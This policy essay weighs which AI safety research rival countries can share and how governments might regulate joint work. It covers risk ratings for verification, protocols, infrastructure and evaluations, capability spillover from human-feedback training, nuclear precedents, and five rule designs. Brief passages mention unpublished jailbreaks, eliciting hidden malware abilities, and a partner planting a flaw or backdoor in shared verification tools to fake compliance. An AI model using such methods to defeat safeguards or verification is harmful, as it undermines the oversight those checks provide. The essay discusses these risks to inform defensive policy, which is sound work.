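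The harm from a leak that can't be recalled also depends on how long the knowledge would otherwise have stayed secret. If a British team plans to post its method online in three months, a Chinese partner who sees it now gets a three-month lead. If the team is working on unpublished ways to break a model's safeguards, the harm could last as long as the weakness does. Officials could therefore do more good by asking what a partner will see before publication than by asking only which country the partner comes from.

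Deciding which research is sensitive takes judgement, and AI makes it harder. Ashdown, a specialist quoted by The Record, said that few subjects are clearly sensitive and that the grey area of projects with unforeseen security effects is growing, with AI "a prime example". Ashdown also warned that overly strict controls could damage the research they are meant to protect, because frontier work depends on speed and collaboration.

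## Which safety research can rival countries share, and what rules would allow it?

Rival countries can most easily share ways of checking claims about AI systems and written standards for handling them safely. Joint tests for dangerous abilities are riskier, because the partners learn how to bring those abilities out. A ban on particular institutions or countries blocks both kinds of work. Officials who review each project can tell the two kinds apart, but this takes expert staff, and governments are short of them.

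### Four risks and four kinds of research

In their April 2025 paper on cooperation between rivals, Bucknall and colleagues try to sort AI safety research by how risky it is to share. They find that official guidance requires researchers to check their partners and topics but includes little on the risks specific to one technology. They identify four such risks for AI safety research. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

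The paper rates four areas of research against these risks. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
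|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and leave out the benefits of cooperation. Nothing scored worse than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say rivals need not avoid the two riskier areas. The paper doesn't rate interpretability or alignment training, which make up much of safety research.

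Protocols score best largely because they write down what everyone already knows, which makes them safe to share but means they involve little new research. The main danger is that governments sometimes push for international standards that favour their own companies. Some protocols would still be very useful. For example, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents, which requires a common definition of an incident.

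### Checking a training run, or testing for malware

Suppose the US and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size, and their scientists develop a tool that confirms how much computing power a run used. The tool shows a rival only whether a declaration is true, without improving anyone's model, and each side knows in advance what it must declare. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

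The other two risks are harder to remove. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may also see how the owner guards it. A partner could plant a flaw in the tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The history of encryption supports this advice up to a point, since public review can find a weakness quickly but take years to get it removed. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, approved a random number generator that the National Security Agency had promoted. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST didn't withdraw the generator until 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened suspicion that this had happened.

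A more basic limitation is that much verification technology was still immature when the paper came out. Methods for proving mathematically that software meets a specification could not handle language models, and secure ways to measure computing power were at an early stage. Rivals could share this research fairly safely, but they might wait years for reliable tools.

Now suppose the same scientists want to test whether a model can write malware. They look for methods that draw out its full ability, and these can also improve its everyday performance. For example, researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers later built that instruction into some reasoning models. A partner who learns an unpublished method of this kind can take it home and use it.

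The test can help a rival in other ways. A developer who wants a model that writes malware can use the scores to measure progress. The scientists need expert knowledge of cyberattacks to write the test, and they may have to give each other access to the model to run it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work on less sensitive faults, such as false or biased answers. This work would be worthwhile, but it would not address the dangers that worry governments most.

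### Can safety be separated from capability?

Sharing safety research is much harder because some of it also makes AI more powerful. The standard example is training on human feedback, which began as alignment work.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017 by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, presented a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the researchers then trained the main system to score well with that model. After about 900 choices, a simulated robot had learned to do backflips.

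In 2022 OpenAI reported using the method on language models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT later that year, so a technique for making AI do what people want helped turn language models into a mass-market product.

Security officials have reason to worry about this training even if it did not make the models more capable, because an army or a rival company mostly cares whether a model does useful work when asked. Whether the training made the models more capable is debatable. The small model presumably knew less than GPT-3, and OpenAI found that the training lowered scores on some standard language tests.

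Other safety methods have much less capability spillover. Removing texts about biological hazards from the training data makes a model worse at a dangerous subject, and there is no obvious reason it would make the model better at anything else. A method for drawing out hidden abilities, however, is already close to capability research. "Safety research" is therefore too broad a category for a rule about spillover.

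People who favour sharing reply that published safety methods help everyone avoid accidents. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, so Americans benefit if its developers know how to filter out hazardous data. This argument is strongest for methods that bring little profit, because companies might not develop them on their own. It is weaker for human feedback, which companies would adopt anyway for commercial reasons and which also makes the rival's model more useful. In both cases, sharing helps only if the rival uses the method.

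Concerns about spillover are also mainly about publication, because a ban on joint work doesn't stop developers in Beijing from using a published method. If officials think a method would help a rival too much, they need to ask whether the team should publish it.

### Nuclear locks and nuclear tests

The United States set an encouraging precedent in the early 1960s when it described to the Soviet Union the locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both governments feared an accidental war, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had good locks. But the precedent fits a filter for hazardous data better than it fits alignment training, because training a model with human feedback also makes it more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

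Rival countries have worked together on verification before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to work out how to check a limit on the size of such tests. Their governments had signed a treaty setting that limit in 1974, but did not ratify it until 1990. Verification would be harder for AI, because a large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a training run may look from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre.

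American and Chinese nuclear scientists also worked together in the 1990s, on guarding nuclear material and verifying disarmament. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when the two countries began cooperating on nuclear matters, the United States was ahead in everything and China was "eager to learn". With that lead, the United States could choose what to teach. In AI, the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading American models, so either side could lose a real advantage through a careless explanation, though each also has more to learn from the other.

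That exchange ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A spying scandal could end an AI programme just as easily. The programme would also need the consent of the companies that own the leading AI models, whereas governments controlled the nuclear weapons. A company may refuse to hand over a method that two governments have agreed to share.

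### Lists of institutions and countries

Governments could write the rules for joint research in at least five ways. The table covers only leaks through joint research, because none of these designs would stop company insiders, hackers or distillation.

| Design | What it permits | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by institution | Work with any unlisted partner | Harmless projects with listed partners | Knowledge that unlisted partners pass on |
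| Ban by country | Work with allies; privately funded work with rivals | Nearly all publicly funded work with rivals | Published results and privately funded work |
| Case-by-case review | Projects whose risks officials accept | Delay and expert staff | Whatever reviewers misjudge or partners hide |
| Exemption for publishable safety work | Joint work on methods the team will publish | Disputes over what counts as safety | Early access and know-how |
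| Neutral host | Joint experiments on the host's computers | Machines, staff and security | Results and what colleagues learn from each other |

Canada and the US Defense Department already use lists of institutions, which are easy to use because a researcher can check a name in a minute. But the lists apply regardless of the content of the work. For example, the Pentagon's ban on defence money for work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences covers a joint standard for accident reports as well as a joint malware test.

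Some American politicians want to go further. Tim Walberg, who chairs the House education committee, argues in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *In New Report Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships* that dangerous partnerships are presented as purely academic. He supports Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act. The bill would cut off individual researchers and also deny defence money to universities that partner with risky entities under a foreign adversary's control, according to the Select Committee.

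Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, also want Congress to pass the bill. They found that American researchers have kept publishing with Chinese defence laboratories despite the newer security policies, and argue that researchers often can't tell whether a partner has military ties. They estimate the American funding involved at $943.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Funded $1 Billion in Research With Chinese Labs, Report Says* (2026).

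This is a reasonable argument against relying on disclosure alone, but the evidence has limits. The study includes papers from January 2019 onwards, two years before the presidential memorandum on disclosure. A joint paper also doesn't show how closely its authors worked together or what the Chinese side learned. One of the study's three authors is also an investigator for Moolenaar's committee.

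If a ban covers a whole country, as the White House budget office has proposed, officials don't have to uncover a partner's hidden military ties or secret funder. But the ban also ends publicly funded joint work with that country, apart from a few narrow exceptions.

According to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), the proposal is likely to face legal challenges. The AAU (2026), which represents leading research universities, argues in its comment on the rule that Congress gave the budget office power over the financial management of grants, not over which scholars may work together. This objection is about who may impose a ban, so Congress could answer it by passing one itself.

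Critics quoted in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) warn of a "near-complete decoupling" of American and Chinese science. That seems exaggerated, since the ban would not cover privately funded work, but it might be nearly accurate for university groups that depend on federal grants.

### Reviewing projects one at a time

Two bodies that advise the US government recommend judging each project on its own risks. The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) recommended that agencies decide before awarding a grant whether the work belongs in an open or a restricted setting. Open would be the default, and anyone who wanted a restriction would have to justify it. The restriction would apply only to that grant, whereas under the SAFE Research Act a whole university could lose its defence funding.

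The committee accepted that some knowledge would reach adversaries. It argued that a country that leads in innovation can "run faster" than its competitors and replace what it loses. It also wanted the government to start by asking who is trying to use a technology against the United States, and how, instead of starting from lists of critical technologies. Officials reviewing a joint AI safety project would then ask what the Chinese armed forces could do with the method, instead of whether the project counts as AI.

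The NSF asked JASON, an independent group of scientists, for advice on drawing up a list of sensitive research areas. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) advised against a list, because two projects in the same narrow field can carry very different risks, and a list detailed enough to separate them would be too unwieldy to maintain. The group worked out a procedure for the NSF instead.

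Under JASON's procedure, the lead researcher first states whether the project could affect national security. If so, the researcher describes the intended use, how close the technology is to practical application, and whether it goes beyond what is already public. An NSF officer, with help from security experts, then separately assesses the project, mainly to decide whether the research would have a "significant, direct, and predictable" effect on national security. If it would, the NSF, the researcher and the university agree on safeguards.

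A team writing a common format for accident reports would need to add only a sentence or two to its application, while a team trying to draw out a model's hidden malware capabilities might have to narrow the project, secure its computers or get approval before publishing. If it needed approval to publish, the project would also lose its exemption from export law as fundamental research.

Parts of the procedure suit AI poorly. JASON reasoned that most early research needs years of investment before it matters for security, and considered a review every three to five years a good start. But a new way to bypass a model's safeguards can be used the day someone finds it, and a grant may outlast several generations of models. The NSF would therefore have to review a project again whenever it changed direction.

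JASON also found that the NSF lacked the security expertise to do this across all its programmes and would need several years to build it. Britain already leaves most decisions to case-by-case judgement, and MPs found the system too slow. A review can also miss a partner's hidden funder, such as the institute that MI5 named in September 2026.

The National Academies see a US lead as a reason to keep research open, while JASON thinks controls make most sense when the United States is clearly ahead, because a country in a close race could fall behind if it slowed its own researchers. AI now looks more like a close race, so JASON's reasoning counts against controls. The National Academies' argument that the United States can stay ahead by moving faster than its rivals is also less reassuring than it was in 2022.

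An earlier JASON study, which the NSF commissioned and released, stressed the value of foreign talent and the harm that new restrictions can do. JASON still held those views in 2024, but warned that China was steering basic research towards military needs and limiting the information that leaves the country. This could greatly reduce what Americans gain from working with Chinese institutions.

A later National Academies roundtable called for protecting research, keeping it open and spending more on it, according to AAU's *National Academies Report Says U.S. Must Prioritize Research Security*. These recommendations don't settle what to do when protection and openness conflict.

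### An exemption for safety work

Governments could approve the easy cases in advance with a standing exemption for safety research that a team intends to publish. No major body seems to have proposed one for AI. The closest proposal is probably the National Academies' call for a presidential order confirming that fundamental research in every field should stay as unrestricted as possible.

In the United States, a safety exemption would mostly affect grant conditions, because export law already exempts published work. It would make more difference in Canada, whose affiliation policy has no exception for fundamental research. With the exemption, a team in Toronto could use a federal grant to build a verification tool with a listed institute in Beijing, as long as it published the tool.

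It is difficult to decide what counts as safety research. If the exemption covered everything that researchers describe that way, people working on capabilities would soon present their projects as safety work. A short list of activities would be easier to enforce. It might include accident reporting, verification tools and the filtering of hazardous data, and exclude private answer keys, unpublished jailbreaks and ways to draw out hidden abilities. Officials would have to update it often, an objection JASON raised to lists of research areas. But an outdated list of permitted activities does less damage, because a project missing from it would go to ordinary review.

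Some knowledge would still leak through conversation, though a publication deadline would limit the foreign partner's head start. Supporters of the SAFE Research Act would presumably oppose the whole idea, since their bill treats writing a joint paper as a prohibited collaboration.

### Joint work on a neutral host's computers

The last design would put the experiment in a third country. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research, comparable to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and note that a United Nations advisory body has also called for shared AI infrastructure. Singapore would be a natural host because it has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on safety priorities.

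American and Chinese teams could then test a model on the host's machines and leave with only the results. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure systems that keep test data private. With such a system, an evaluator could use questions about dangerous viruses without showing the partner the answers. This would solve one of the hardest problems in joint testing, if both sides trusted the hardware and the people running it.

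The paper nevertheless rates infrastructure as one of the riskier areas. A partner could use the computers to build something harmful, or could hide a backdoor in the shared software. But misuse is easier to notice on a shared machine than in a partner's own laboratory.

A cluster would also be expensive and slow to build. ITER, a fusion energy project that includes the United States, China and Russia, was nine years behind schedule when Bucknall and colleagues wrote their paper. A similar delay would make an AI cluster useless for the models it was meant to test. Renting space in an existing data centre would be faster, but the host would still need American chips and therefore American permission for some uses.

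Using a neutral location would not avoid the proposed US ban either, because the ban covers projects with many partners. Particle physicists have the same worry. One scientist quoted in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) said the rule "could jeopardize the whole future of high-energy physics".
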